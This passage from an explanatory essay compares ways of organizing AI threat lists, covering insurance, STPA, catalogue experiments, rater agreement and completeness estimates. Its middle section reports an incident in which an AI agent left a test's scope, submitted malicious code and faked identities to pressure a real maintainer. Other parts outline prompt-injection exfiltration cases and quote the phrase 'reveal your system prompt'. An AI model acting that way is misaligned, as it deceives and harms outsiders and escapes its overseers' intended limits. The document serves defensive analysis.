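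Insurance is a harder test of the idea, because insurers have to pay when the harm occurs. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats, mostly from OWASP and MITRE, with 26 insurance items. Fourteen of the items advertise cover for AI, six are older types of policy such as cyber and crime insurance, and six are actual or expected exclusions of AI losses. Three people coded each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and insurance item from public material.

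| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised as covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear under the policy's wording | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | |

The figure of 243 is an upper limit because Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's publicity named it or described it broadly enough to include it. They note that the contract's terms may differ.

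Insurers pay for harm, but the study shows that payment also depends on the cause, so a company could not tell from a list of harms alone whether it was covered. If a fake video of an executive persuades an employee to transfer money, one policy may pay for the response to the fake, but whether the company recovers the money depends on the wording of its crime insurance. If a planted message makes the mail assistant leak a file, coverage under a cyber policy may depend on whether prompt injection counts as unauthorized access to a computer system.

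The mail assistant also has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to material from strangers and the ability to communicate externally. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that clearly covered or clearly excluded this combination, and they recommend removing one of the three before relying on insurance. An insurer would have good reason to agree, since the company chose the configuration that makes the theft possible.

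Thousands of companies may depend on the same model. If it fails, they could all make insurance claims at once, and no product in the study covers that accumulated loss. This risk is hard to see in a list of techniques because it depends on how many customers one provider has.

Insurance coverage doesn't match reported harm very closely either. Leung and colleagues cite a companion paper that compared the same threats with 3,054 incidents. Seven products advertised cover for model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three advertised cover for deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The mismatch may arise partly because nobody reports drift as an incident. A model that gets slightly worse every month can cost its owner a lot without any single event to report.

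### One harm, many causes

The main objection to harm-centric lists is that one harm can have several unrelated causes, so a developer can't tell from the harm's name what to fix. An insurer who has to ask about the cause has run into the same problem. The objection also applies to the outcomes in OWASP's top ten.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, starts with harm and works back to its causes. It treats accidents as failures of control. A controller is a person or machine that gives commands to something else and gets feedback about what happened.

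Imagine that the mail assistant can give clients access to shared folders. The analysis has four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The team decides which losses it can't accept, such as a client's secrets reaching a competitor. It then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here, one hazard is that an outsider has access to someone else's files. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: outsiders must never have that access.
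2. **Control structure.** The team draws who controls what. The user instructs the assistant, the assistant tells the file store to open or close a folder, and the file store reports who has access.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each command and checks four ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. **Causal scenarios.** The team works out why each unsafe action might happen, or why the file store might fail to carry out a safe one.

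For the command that gives a client access to a folder, the third step might look like this:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't take it when needed | The client never receives a safety notice and keeps using a faulty product |
| The assistant takes it when it shouldn't | An outsider gets access to a client's folder |
| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant opens the folder before the user has removed another client's files |
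| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Access continues after the contract ends, or ends before the client has copied the notice |

The first row is one that a security team could easily miss, because an assistant that shares nothing looks perfectly secure.

Scenarios for the second row include a planted message, the assistant confusing two clients, and the assistant having out-of-date information about who works for the client. The company could make the user confirm the recipient, which might catch all three, or have the file store check the recipient against a current list. When access lasts too long, the assistant may have given the right command and the file store may not have carried it out. In that case, the fix is better feedback, so that someone finds out that the command failed.

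The objection holds for a bare list of harms, but STPA adds the missing steps. This takes work because the team needs a diagram of its own system, much as Shostack recommended, and a company with a different system will need a different diagram. Both companies can start from the same losses, which a harm-centric list can supply.

People have begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to an existing safety argument for an AI system and derived a list of unsafe control actions. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it alongside other safety measures or to check what they cover. This modest recommendation is probably right, because STPA still depends on analysts thinking of the losses and drawing the diagram correctly.

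*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to loss of control, one of the EU code's four risks. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. An unchanged safeguard can therefore become inadequate when the company installs a more capable model behind it.

### An attack without an outside attacker

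In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Some of the agents targeted real people instead. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

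In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. AISI found no resulting harm.

The agent was trying to complete the task AISI had given it. No outsider had planted an instruction or tampered with the model. The incident could go in any of the four kinds of list, though it would not fit very well in any of them.

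| Kind of list | Possible entry | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker-centric | Supply-chain compromise; social engineering | The attacker was the tester's own agent |
| Vulnerability-centric | Excessive agency: open internet access without live monitoring | The entry doesn't explain why the agent used its access this way |
| Asset-centric | The project's code and the maintainer's account | Neither belonged to AISI |
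| Harm-centric | An AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | The attack failed, so there was little damage to record |

The techniques are familiar, and the project's defenders could use an attacker-centric list much as they would against a human. AISI would get less from it, since defenders don't normally count the system they are testing among the likely attackers. An inventory of AISI's own assets would have helped even less, because the target was someone else's project and the agents did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems.

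A harm-centric list at least counts the stranger's loss. It has a different weakness here, because a failed attack scores low on damage. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A tracker that sorted incidents by severity could put this incident near the bottom, below a chatbot's expensive mistake, although it is probably much more informative about what might happen next. CSET's near-miss category helps with this.

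The MIT repository's question about intent is also hard to answer. The agent deliberately tried to deceive the maintainer, but in its written reasoning it described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they asked it directly, it usually said an attack would harm a real person. A further addition that explicitly ruled out attacking stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

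Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea of motivated reasoning, in which the model concludes that its approach is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. One coder could reasonably mark the incident as intentional because of the deception, and another as unintentional because harming a real person was not the stated aim.

An analyst using STPA doesn't have to settle this. AISI's decision to give the agents internet access was a control action, and the loss to prevent was harm to people outside the test. The action was unsafe without monitoring that could block an agent while it was running. It also lasted too long, because AISI had accepted open access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. The constraint on safeguards is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch.

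AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that an agent can solve each task in the intended way. In a few runs, a faulty prompt had implied that the agent couldn't solve the task that way. AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, so these controls do not depend on knowing what the agent intended.

All this is easier to see in hindsight, and AISI says it had not expected the agents to target real people. But a team using STPA would have had to consider what an agent built to hack could do to strangers once it had internet access, and whether anyone could stop it in time. It could have done that without predicting the fake identities or the reasoning behind them.

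## Who can use which list, and for what?

People who disagree about how to organize a threat list often have different jobs. Shostack says that whether to start from assets depends on who you are, and the same is true of the other groupings.

| User | Question | Grouping that answers it directly | Translation needed from other groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What do I fix? | Weakness | From a technique or harm to the flaw that allows it |
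| Detection engineer, who writes the rules that raise alarms | What would I see? | None, though technique comes closest | From a technique to the traces it leaves in logs |
| Red-teamer | What do I try? | Technique | From a weakness or asset to an attack on it |
| Owner of data or weights | What could I lose? | Asset | From a technique to what it lets an attacker reach |
| Executive or auditor | What would it cost? | Harm | From an attack or flaw to money, people and legal duties |

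In the mail example, a developer could learn from ATLAS that the file was sent out through the agent's tools, but would still have to work out that the mail tool can do more than the job requires. OWASP's entry on excessive agency starts with that flaw. A red-teamer can learn from the entry where the application is weak, but not what input would exploit the weakness.

*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, praises OWASP's list as clear and practical but notes that it isn't meant to categorize attackers' tactics and techniques in detail. Turning each entry into tests is fairly routine for red teams. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* recommends writing some starting prompts for each entry, varying them by paraphrase, translation and obfuscation, and defining what counts as a violation.

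Working out the cost is harder, because an executive needs to know how often an incident will happen and how expensive it will be, and most threat lists contain neither figure. Insurance might offer a shortcut, but Leung and colleagues, writing in May 2026, knew of no earlier work that had matched the main AI threat lists to named insurance products in as much detail as theirs. Auditors can use any list with stable entry names for one part of their job, checking that a company did what it promised.

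### What a detector can see

A detection engineer can use only what the company's systems record. After analyzing more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in conventional software, Undercoffer and Pinkston argued in *Modeling Computer Attacks* that categories should therefore be based only on what the target can observe. They objected to Howard's scheme, which sorts attackers into types such as spies, terrorists and teenagers, because an intrusion-detection system can't tell a terrorist from a teenager. An attacker thinks about objectives, tools and the risk of exposure, while a victim wants to know what happened, who is affected and where the intrusion came from.

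Killourhy, Maxion and Tan (2004), in *A defense-centric taxonomy based on attack manifestations*, grouped 25 attacks by the anomalies each one produces in sensor data, then checked which attacks an intrusion-detection system could detect. Their grouping predicted the system's success better than a well-known attacker-centric taxonomy did, probably because attackers with the same goal can leave very different traces. One intruder might become an administrator by crashing a program and another by logging in with a stolen password, and a system that detects the crash may miss the login.

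Evidence of this kind is rare. *Towards a Cyber Conflict Taxonomy* (Applegate and Stavrou, 2013) found that the vast majority of threat taxonomies were attacker-centric, and counted this taxonomy among the few designed from the defender's side. But 25 attacks is a small sample, and grouping attacks by the kind of data a detector reads has a built-in advantage at predicting what the detector will catch.

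The result is also weaker evidence against ATLAS than against the attacker-centric taxonomies that Killourhy and colleagues criticized. Those taxonomies sort attacks by broad goals, whereas many ATLAS techniques are specific enough to log. For example, the company can log exfiltration through an agent's tool, though not prompt crafting.

Grouping threats by trace would sort the mail example differently from all four kinds of list. The log shows an attachment going to an unfamiliar address whether an outsider steals the file or the assistant sends it to the wrong client by mistake. The two events would share an entry, and one rule could flag both. That entry would be less useful to a developer because it doesn't distinguish a planted instruction from a model's mistake.

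### Starting from assets in the car industry

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) compares STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that starts from assets. A STRIDE team goes through a system diagram element by element and ranks the threats at the end. An eSTRIDE team first marks the assets on the diagram and decides how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one matters. It then follows the important assets from source to destination and skips threats to the properties that matter less. For example, integrity may be vital for a truck's software update and confidentiality unimportant, so the team looks for ways to tamper with the update and ignores leaks.

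The study took place at two companies. One makes trucks and buses and had staff with security training. The other develops autonomous driving, and its participants were mostly security novices. At each company, one team of three or four people used each method on the same system.

| Result | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Driving company, STRIDE | Driving company, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
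| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats among them | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Reported threats marked incorrect | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Working time | 3h 50m | 5h 10m | 7h | 5h 45m |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

STRIDE and eSTRIDE were about equally productive, but the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found all four that the STRIDE team had found. At the driving company, it found 11 that the STRIDE team missed, and missed two that the STRIDE team found. Tuma and colleagues found no evidence that eSTRIDE produced high-priority threats sooner, since its teams spent time on assets first.

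Most of the truck maker's 15 rejected threats were too vague to assess. Tuma and colleagues quote one: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat by stating which data an attacker could collect and what that data would give access to. Thinking about assets may have helped the team be specific, though its extra member may also have helped.

Each company had only one team per method, so some of the difference could come from the people. Tuma and colleagues had also designed eSTRIDE, and they graded the threats themselves, consulting the companies' experts on unclear cases. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) call the results of earlier STRIDE experiments inconclusive on some measures and say practitioners have little evidence for choosing a technique.

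Even taken at face value, the result supports starting an analysis from assets more than organizing a list by asset, because both methods used STRIDE's six threat categories. All four teams spent time debating what those categories meant, especially how spoofing differs from tampering and repudiation.

The novices also had trouble ranking what they found. The researchers agreed with 73% of the priorities that the truck maker's STRIDE team assigned, but with only 32% at the driving company, where the researchers lowered half of the priorities. A list that leaves all the ranking to its readers may therefore suit security specialists better than the average development team.

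### Can a catalogue replace an expert?

In a doctoral thesis, Labunets describes two 2014 experiments that tested this with a remotely operated airport control tower, where cameras and sensors replace the view from the window. Some participants used an air-traffic catalogue with 32 threats in 155 pages, and others used a general German government catalogue with 621 threats in about 2,500 pages. Air-traffic security experts then rated the participants' proposed threats and controls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

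In the first experiment, 18 master's students worked in pairs. Those with the short catalogue scored higher than those with the long one for threats (3.33 against 3.08) but lower for controls (3.27 against 3.58). So neither catalogue was clearly better, although the students considered the short one more useful.

The second experiment had 15 air-traffic professionals, who worked alone:

| Group | People | Threats | Controls |
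|---|---|---|---|
| No security expertise, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Security expertise, without a catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Security expertise, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |

De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues report in *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls* that non-experts with catalogues matched the quality of experts without them. The thesis supports a weaker claim, because although the gap was small, the statistical test could not establish that the groups were within 0.7 points of each other. Both groups also averaged between "poor" and "fair", so the non-experts came close to a rather low standard.

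Catalogues had a larger effect on the experts, who did much better with one than without. The difference was statistically significant, though based on nine people. One participant advised starting from one's own experience, then using the catalogue to cover anything forgotten. Non-experts used it as a starting point and cared more about how easy it was to navigate. A participant who had no catalogue watched colleagues with the general one keep "getting lost in the pages" and come up with the same two or three items. Another complained that the general catalogue didn't link threats directly to controls, although it did have links in a separate section.

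OWASP's list has ten entries and CWE's has 956, a similar difference in size. A developer new to security will probably get further with OWASP's list, while a specialist checking for omissions can make better use of CWE's. The experiments don't show which grouping works best, because the two catalogues they compared differed in subject and length as well as in headings.

### Three methods on one AI system

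*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* reports a more recent trial on a small company's system, which is similar to the mail assistant. The system reads customers' email and attachments and generates market reports. The researchers applied three methods to it and checked which entries in OWASP's 2025 list each method found. Nine of the ten entries were relevant.

| Method | How it organizes threats | OWASP entries found, of nine |
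|---|---|---|
| AIaaS | By asset group, using STRIDE's categories | 3 |
| ADMIn | By attacks on datasets, models and inputs | 4 |
| ThreatFinderAI | By asset, linked to attack scenarios | 4 |

All three methods found sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption. Only AIaaS missed prompt injection. None found excessive agency, improper output handling, supply chain risks, system prompt leakage or misinformation, so organizing by asset or by attack made less difference than the omissions all three shared. The groupings also overlap, since ADMIn's datasets and models are themselves assets.

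Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods from a written report, without having used them. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven measures, including usefulness and effort. This is weak evidence that asset headings help, because ThreatFinderAI was also the only method with a software tool, and it draws on ATLAS and an OWASP knowledge base.

The developers rated AIaaS above ADMIn for identifying important threats, even though AIaaS had missed prompt injection, one of the three threats they valued most. The researchers suggest that ADMIn scored lower because much of it concerns attacks on models, and the developers' company rents its models from a supplier. When asked what would make them adopt a method, the developers said they wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their ticketing system.

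### Do two people choose the same entry?

A list is also hard to use if colleagues file the same incident under different headings. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents into attacks and accidents, and each calls half of them attacks. If they chose at random, they would both say "attack" 25% of the time and both say "accident" 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved. If they agree on 80 incidents, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 60%.

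Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labeled 300 records of how organizations responded to AI incidents. They agreed on about 97% of records for both "incident investigation" and "conflict of interest protections", but kappa was 0.88 for the first and 0.17 for the second. Nearly all of their agreement on conflicts of interest was on records where neither applied the label. Only ten records received it from either person, and only one received it from both.

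Some published agreement scores for classifying AI incidents are very high. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports 0.89 for engineers who sorted a sample of 31 AI service failures by four root causes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect 1.00 for six classes of AI failure, but two people classified only 20 incidents, and one of them had written the classes. Both people put fabricated legal citations under legal liability, the consequence, instead of hallucination, the mechanism. Another pair could easily have chosen hallucination.

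Harm seems harder to classify. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's two reviewers had an agreement score of only 0.31 on severity. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people applied a set of tags for AI security incidents to five cases. Their tags overlapped by 71% on average, not corrected for chance, and they disagreed most about harm. Two of the three had much less background in the subject than the third, so clearer guidelines might help. These studies used different incidents and different numbers of categories, so they are only weak evidence that causes are easier to agree on than harms.

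*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses kappa to compare OWASP's expert ranking with the incident record. It reports a kappa of 0.20, with a margin of error that includes zero, the value expected by chance.

High agreement among the people using a list doesn't make the list useful. Two people would almost always agree on whether an incident involved a language model, but knowing that wouldn't help anyone fix the problem.

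### What carries over to AI, and what to test next

The finding about catalogues probably applies best to AI, because it is more about what readers know than what they are protecting. But AI lists change faster than the air-traffic catalogue, so a non-expert is more likely to use an old edition.

The eSTRIDE result should carry over where there are few assets and they follow known paths, as a truck's software update does. Model weights fit that description, but an agent that chooses its own tools doesn't, because the team can't draw every path in advance.

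Killourhy and colleagues' result applies more easily to an agent's actions than to its inputs. However the planted instruction is worded, the theft still requires the assistant to send the file somewhere. But an assistant that emails new people every day will produce many harmless events that look like the theft.

A direct comparison of the four groupings would start with one set of threats, say 60, with identical descriptions and advice. The researchers would arrange them in four ways, by technique, weakness, asset and harm, and randomly assign each participant one version or no list at all. Everyone would work on the same mail assistant, with flaws that the researchers had planted, but on the task that fits their job:

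- developers would repair it, and the score would be the share of planted flaws they fixed;
- detection engineers would write rules, which the researchers would test on attacks the engineers hadn't seen and on ordinary mail;
- red-teamers would have a fixed number of hours to break in;
- data owners would choose which files to keep away from the assistant, and the researchers would check what later attacks could still reach;
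- executives would estimate losses for incidents whose real cost the researchers knew.

Graders wouldn't know which version each participant had used. Pairs of participants would also classify the same 100 incidents, so that their agreement (kappa) could be measured for each grouping.

If the table of users is right, developers should do best with the weakness version, data owners with the asset version, executives with the harm version, and red-teamers and detection engineers with the technique version. If every group does equally well with all four, compilers could work on the search function instead of debating headings.

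The experiment would need about 64 people per version, or 320 for each job, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions. The studies of threat modeling and catalogues described here had at most 18 participants per experiment. Using identical entries would also miss part of the effect of grouping, because someone compiling a list of weaknesses would split some threats that someone compiling a list of harms would merge. A second experiment could give four teams of compilers the same incident reports and let each write its own list.

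## Can anyone tell whether a list is complete?

Four teams that wrote lists from the same incident reports would leave different things out, and none could find its own omissions by rereading its list. Each team would need to compare its list with something else, such as new incidents or another team's list. Some people who compile lists instead cross two sets of headings to make a grid, so that they can check the cell for each pair.

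### Lists that grow by observation

MITRE adds a technique to ATLAS once an attacker has used it or a researcher has made it work. ATLAS had 30 techniques when its website launched (MITRE, 2021), 66 by version 5.0, 84 in version 5.1 according to Leung and colleagues, and 101 in the July 2026 release.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 |
| Version 5.0, autumn 2025 | 66 | 46 |
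| Version 5.1, November 2025 | 84 | 56 |
| July 2026 | 101 | 77 |

The list gained 18 techniques between two consecutive releases in autumn 2025, more than in the following eight months. A list can grow because its compilers catch up with old attacks or divide existing entries, so attackers didn't necessarily invent 18 techniques that autumn. In June 2026, for example, MITRE added the theft of web session cookies, which ATT&CK already listed as an attack on conventional systems. In July it split the poisoning of an agent's tools into three sub-techniques, covering the tool's definition, its code and its responses. Attackers have already used the code sub-technique. A poisoned mail tool can send the user's message correctly while adding the attacker as a hidden recipient.

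The total can also fall without any threat going away. ATLAS used to have separate techniques for publishing poisoned datasets and poisoned models. MITRE has replaced them with one technique with sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools.

A list's growth also depends on who contributes to it. Cunningham and Dotter credit one project with helping to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Sixteen organizations contributed, including five banks but only one hospital company. An attack on a bank's chatbot therefore probably has a better chance of reaching the list than one on a hospital's.

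MITRE was still expanding ATT&CK, which is older than ATLAS, in October 2026, when it added techniques for enterprise systems that involve AI. So ATLAS's youth may not be the only reason it is still growing. The same ATT&CK release restored a technique for attacking mobile devices that MITRE had retired several versions earlier, so compilers can't be sure about their deletions either.

The share of new reports that add something to a list is a better sign of whether it is complete than the total number of entries. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract attacks on language models from 932 research papers. In late 2023, about 27% of the reported attacks were new, and the share then settled at about 18%. It would be approaching zero if the list were nearly complete, so many attacks are still missing. The list is less complete for attacks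 that extract information, of which 40% were new, than for jailbreaks, of which about 22% were new. The true shares may be higher, because the extraction tended to miss lesser-known attacks.

Observation can only show that a list is incomplete. Even a share of zero wouldn't prove that the list was complete, because researchers might have stopped looking in new places.

### Grids with a fixed number of cells

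A grid has a fixed number of cells, so a team can check them all. Intel's eight asset types and nine capabilities give 72 cells, and the AI Defense Matrix's eight asset classes and six functions give 48. At ten minutes a cell, a team could go through the larger grid in 12 hours and the smaller one in eight. STPA has four unsafe cases for each command, so a team checking an assistant with 12 commands has 48 questions to answer.

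A team can check every cell and still miss threats. It may think of one way to add to the training data, write it down and move on, although there are five others. The cell is no longer empty, so nobody has a reason to return to it.

Some attacks also need more than one cell. For example, the backdoor in the advertising classifier required the attacker to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to an input. The 72 cells form 2,556 pairs. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 426 hours, or more than ten working weeks, and would still not cover the attacks that need three cells.

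The most serious limit is that a full grid is complete only relative to its chosen rows and columns. Encryption keys, for example, have no row of their own in Intel's grid. Adding them as a ninth asset type would create nine more cells, but nobody could have learned from the first 72 that those nine were missing.

Some headings make it easier to tell whether a list is complete. Dividing threats into those before and after deployment covers every possible time by definition. No list of assets can do that without a row for "everything else", which a team can't usefully check. A company can do better by taking the rows from a dated inventory of its own system. It can then make the modest but checkable claim that it considered every capability over every asset it knew about on that date.

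### What an empty cell means

An empty cell may mean that the threat is impossible, that nobody has studied it, or that the compilers overlooked it. For example, an attack hidden in a picture is impossible while the mail assistant reads only text, but the empty cell becomes a gap in the list if the company later lets the assistant open images.

Iyer and colleagues built a grid of this kind for attacks on models in use rather than in training. It has four rows for what the attacker wants and six columns for the defense the attack gets around. They sorted 507 types of attack into it, of which 401 matched attacks in the papers. The other 106, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, came from security literature outside the collection or from the researchers' own reasoning.

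The column names below are simplified. "Instructions" means attacks that override the developer's instructions, "persuasion" means attacks that talk a model out of its safety training, and "disguise" means attacks that hide a request from filters.

| Attacker's aim | Instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
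| Harmful output | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | Empty | 13 |
| Unauthorized actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | Empty |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | Empty | Empty | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | Empty | 4 | 7 |

Five of the 24 cells are empty. Iyer and colleagues attribute three to gaps in the collected papers and say the other two need attacks that defeat two defenses at once. They don't consider any of the five impossible.

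The clearest example of an unstudied threat is an attacker causing unauthorized actions by changing a model's internal activity while it runs. The attacker could, for instance, steer an agent toward a particular tool. Few outsiders have that kind of access, which may be why the papers don't cover this threat.

Two of the cells are empty mainly because of how the researchers classified the attacks. The papers contained examples of disrupting service through images, audio or video, but the researchers placed them in neighboring cells. In one example, altered video made a model produce more than 200 times as much output.

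The other empty cell is stolen information through indirect injection, which describes the theft in the mail example. ATLAS has had cases of it for some time. In 2023, researchers used a prompt in a shared document to extract users' conversations from Google's Bard, and in 2024 others showed that a message in a public Slack channel could extract data from a private one. Iyer and colleagues themselves credit two public benchmarks with testing this kind of theft. The cell is probably empty because they file an attack under unauthorized actions whenever it requires the model to do something, such as call a tool. The rule is reasonable, since stopping an action takes different controls from filtering text. But the empty cell could lead a reader to conclude that nobody had tried one of the best-known attacks on AI assistants.

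The two remaining cells are empty because each attack can go in only one place. A picture containing the words "reveal your system prompt" gets past a text filter, but it works only if the model also treats words in a picture as instructions. Attackers can combine the two methods, but the grid has no cell for the combination. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated combined attacks that use indirect injection to get harmful output.

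When Iyer and colleagues had another language model re-sort 200 attacks, it chose the same cell for 80.5% of them. An empty cell may therefore mean that the entry is in a different cell, and anyone who finds one should check the neighboring cells before reporting a gap.

A grid can also be missing whole rows. Iyer and colleagues took their four aims from STRIDE and left out two of its six categories, spoofing and repudiation, because they judged that these don't apply to attacks on a model in use. This is debatable for agents. An outsider who forges a manager's address so that the mail assistant trusts a message is spoofing the manager. The attack might fit under another aim, but the grid has no cell that would remind anyone to look for it.

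The same grid also helps find missing tests. Three widely used benchmarks together cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%, and three others add no further cells. No benchmark covers anything in the row for disrupted service, although one published attack cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. Yet the six covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types, because researchers have concentrated on the same areas as benchmark writers. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure, which is better for finding gaps. Neither figure measures how much of the risk the tests cover, since some cells matter far more than others.

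### Checking one list against other sources

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, looked for threats that ATLAS lacked. They collected 93 threats, 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They also examined 854 machine learning code repositories.

Several threats have been reported as outside ATLAS's coverage, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and the leakage of memorized training data. But ATLAS already had techniques for extracting a model and for data leakage from a language model, so it probably lacked only a recorded example or a more specific version of these attacks. A better candidate for a real gap is another reported threat, in which the attacker repeatedly asks a model which of two inputs it prefers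 and uses the answers to improve a jailbreak. Even this could count as a new way of carrying out an existing technique, depending on how much detail the compilers want.

The most frequent problems in the code repositories included denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, which CWE covers and ATLAS mostly leaves to other lists. A company needs to know about these problems, but their absence from ATLAS is not a defect, because they fall outside its scope.

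*Securing AI Systems*, the guide to known attacks, allows a cleaner test because each of its entries can be looked up in ATLAS and in NIST's taxonomy. It lists eleven main attacks and divides one of them into six. Counting those six in place of the one gives 16 entries.

| Where the attack appears | Number | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 10 | Prompt injection, data poisoning, model extraction and seven others |
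| NIST only | 4 | Attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, Rowhammer |
| ATLAS only | 1 | Code injection |
| Neither | 1 | Adversarial fine-tuning |

Attribute inference reveals something about a person in the training data, such as an illness. Property inference reveals something about the data as a whole, such as the proportion of patients who are women. In prompt stealing, the attacker works out a prompt from the model's output. Rowhammer changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing adjacent memory. Code injection hides a program in something like a model file. Adversarial fine-tuning retrains a model to behave harmfully.

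In June 2025, ATLAS covered 11 of the 16 and NIST covered 14. This doesn't establish that NIST's list is more complete, because the guide draws heavily on the NIST report and the papers it cites, which gave NIST an advantage. ATLAS has also grown a lot since then. Still, the guide includes an attack that both lists lacked, and a company could add it the same day.

For harms, the best-known figure comes from the first edition of the MIT repository. In 2024, Slattery and colleagues checked which of their 23 subdomains of risk each framework mentioned. The average framework mentioned 34% of them, or about eight, and the most comprehensive mentioned 70%.

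Many of these frameworks were never meant to cover the whole field, so a low score may reflect a narrow scope rather than an oversight. Either way, a company that picks a single framework will probably miss most of the subdomains. Reading several helps less than one might expect. If each framework mentioned a random 34% of the 23 subdomains, the chance of five frameworks all missing a given subdomain would be 0.66⁵, or about 13%, which leaves about three unmentioned. Five real frameworks would probably leave more, because they tend to include the same popular risks.

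The 34% may also be too high. Slattery and colleagues built their subdomains from the documents they were scoring, so a risk that no document mentioned couldn't lower any document's score. The repository now has 24 subdomains, so the original 23 were evidently incomplete.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Comparing two lists can give an estimate of how many threats are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch some more and see what share have marks. If 60% do, the first catch was probably about 60% of the fish in the lake.

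Suppose one team lists 60 threats to the mail assistant and another lists 50, with 30 in common. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50 threats, or 60%. If it found the same share of all threats, its 60 entries are 60% of the total:

estimated total = (entries in the first list × entries in the second) / entries in both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the lists have 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different threats, so about 20 are missing from both. The company can't tell from the estimate what those 20 are, but it knows that it should keep looking.

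The method assumes that the teams worked independently. If the second team had copied ten entries from the first list instead of finding ten of its own, the lists would still have 60 and 50 entries, but they would have 40 in common. A different error occurs if the lists really share 30 threats, but ten have such different names that nobody matches them.

| Situation | Entries in common | Estimated total | Different entries counted | Estimated missing |
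|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teams work independently | 30 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| One team copies ten entries | 40 | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Ten matches go unrecognized | 20 | 150 | 90 | 60 |

Copying is the more dangerous error because it makes the lists look more complete than they are. If there are 100 threats, the copied lists miss 30, but the estimate suggests they miss only five. Compilers of AI threat lists regularly read one another's work, as they should. For example, MITRE's entry on poisoned tool definitions cites OWASP's page on the same attack. Anyone comparing ATLAS with OWASP's material would find the attack in both, partly because MITRE had looked at OWASP's page.

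The estimate can be too low even without copying, because some threats are easier to think of than others. Every team will think of prompt injection but hardly any will think of Rowhammer, so two independent lists will share the famous threats and miss the obscure ones.

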